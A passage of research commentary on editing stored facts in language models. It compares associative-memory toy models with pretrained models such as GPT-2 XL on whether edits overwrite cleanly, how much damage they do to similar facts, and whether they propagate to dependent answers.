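If a layer is an associative memory, an edit to it should overwrite the old value cleanly and do more damage to other facts the more their keys overlap with the edited key. If the rest of the model also relies on that memory, the edit should propagate.

Only the swapped MLP clearly shows clean overwriting, and there the researchers replaced the entire store. In the looped model with memory, a third of the facts survived when the memory was switched off, so an edit to the memory can leave a second copy of the old fact elsewhere. Holmov and colleagues could likewise recover old answers from pretrained models after most edits. An old answer can therefore survive an edit even if the edited site is a genuine memory.

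The clearest similarity between the two kinds of model is that edits do more damage to facts that resemble the edited one. In the looped model with memory, facts stored in the same small MLP changed more often when their internal states were more similar to the edited fact's, and pretrained models show comparable correlations. Damage also depends on how the edit changes the weights. Changing one row of the small MLP's output matrix altered 6% to 30% of the other facts stored there, while changing all 320 rows altered 78% to 92%, with no gain in direct success. The full write was a plain outer product without the covariance correction, so it was harsher than the usual rank-one edit.

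Edits propagated reliably only in the models with a shared memory, whereas edits to pretrained models often fail to change the answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. Many recent open models also route tokens to small MLPs, but each layer has its own set. A fact written into one layer's set is not automatically available to later layers, so these models may lack the shared memory that the study found to matter.

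These effects are unlikely to be the same size in models like GPT-2 XL. Nishi and colleagues' model has a running state of only 24 entries for 2,048 entities, and one edit could cut its accuracy by three-quarters. In GPT-2 XL, a single rank-one edit lowered Meng and colleagues' score on neighbouring subjects by less than three points. The toy models also represent each entity as a single token, so experiments on them don't test whether an edit also applies to a subject's other names. Garcia and colleagues' model has no later layers that could amplify an edited value or restore the old answer.
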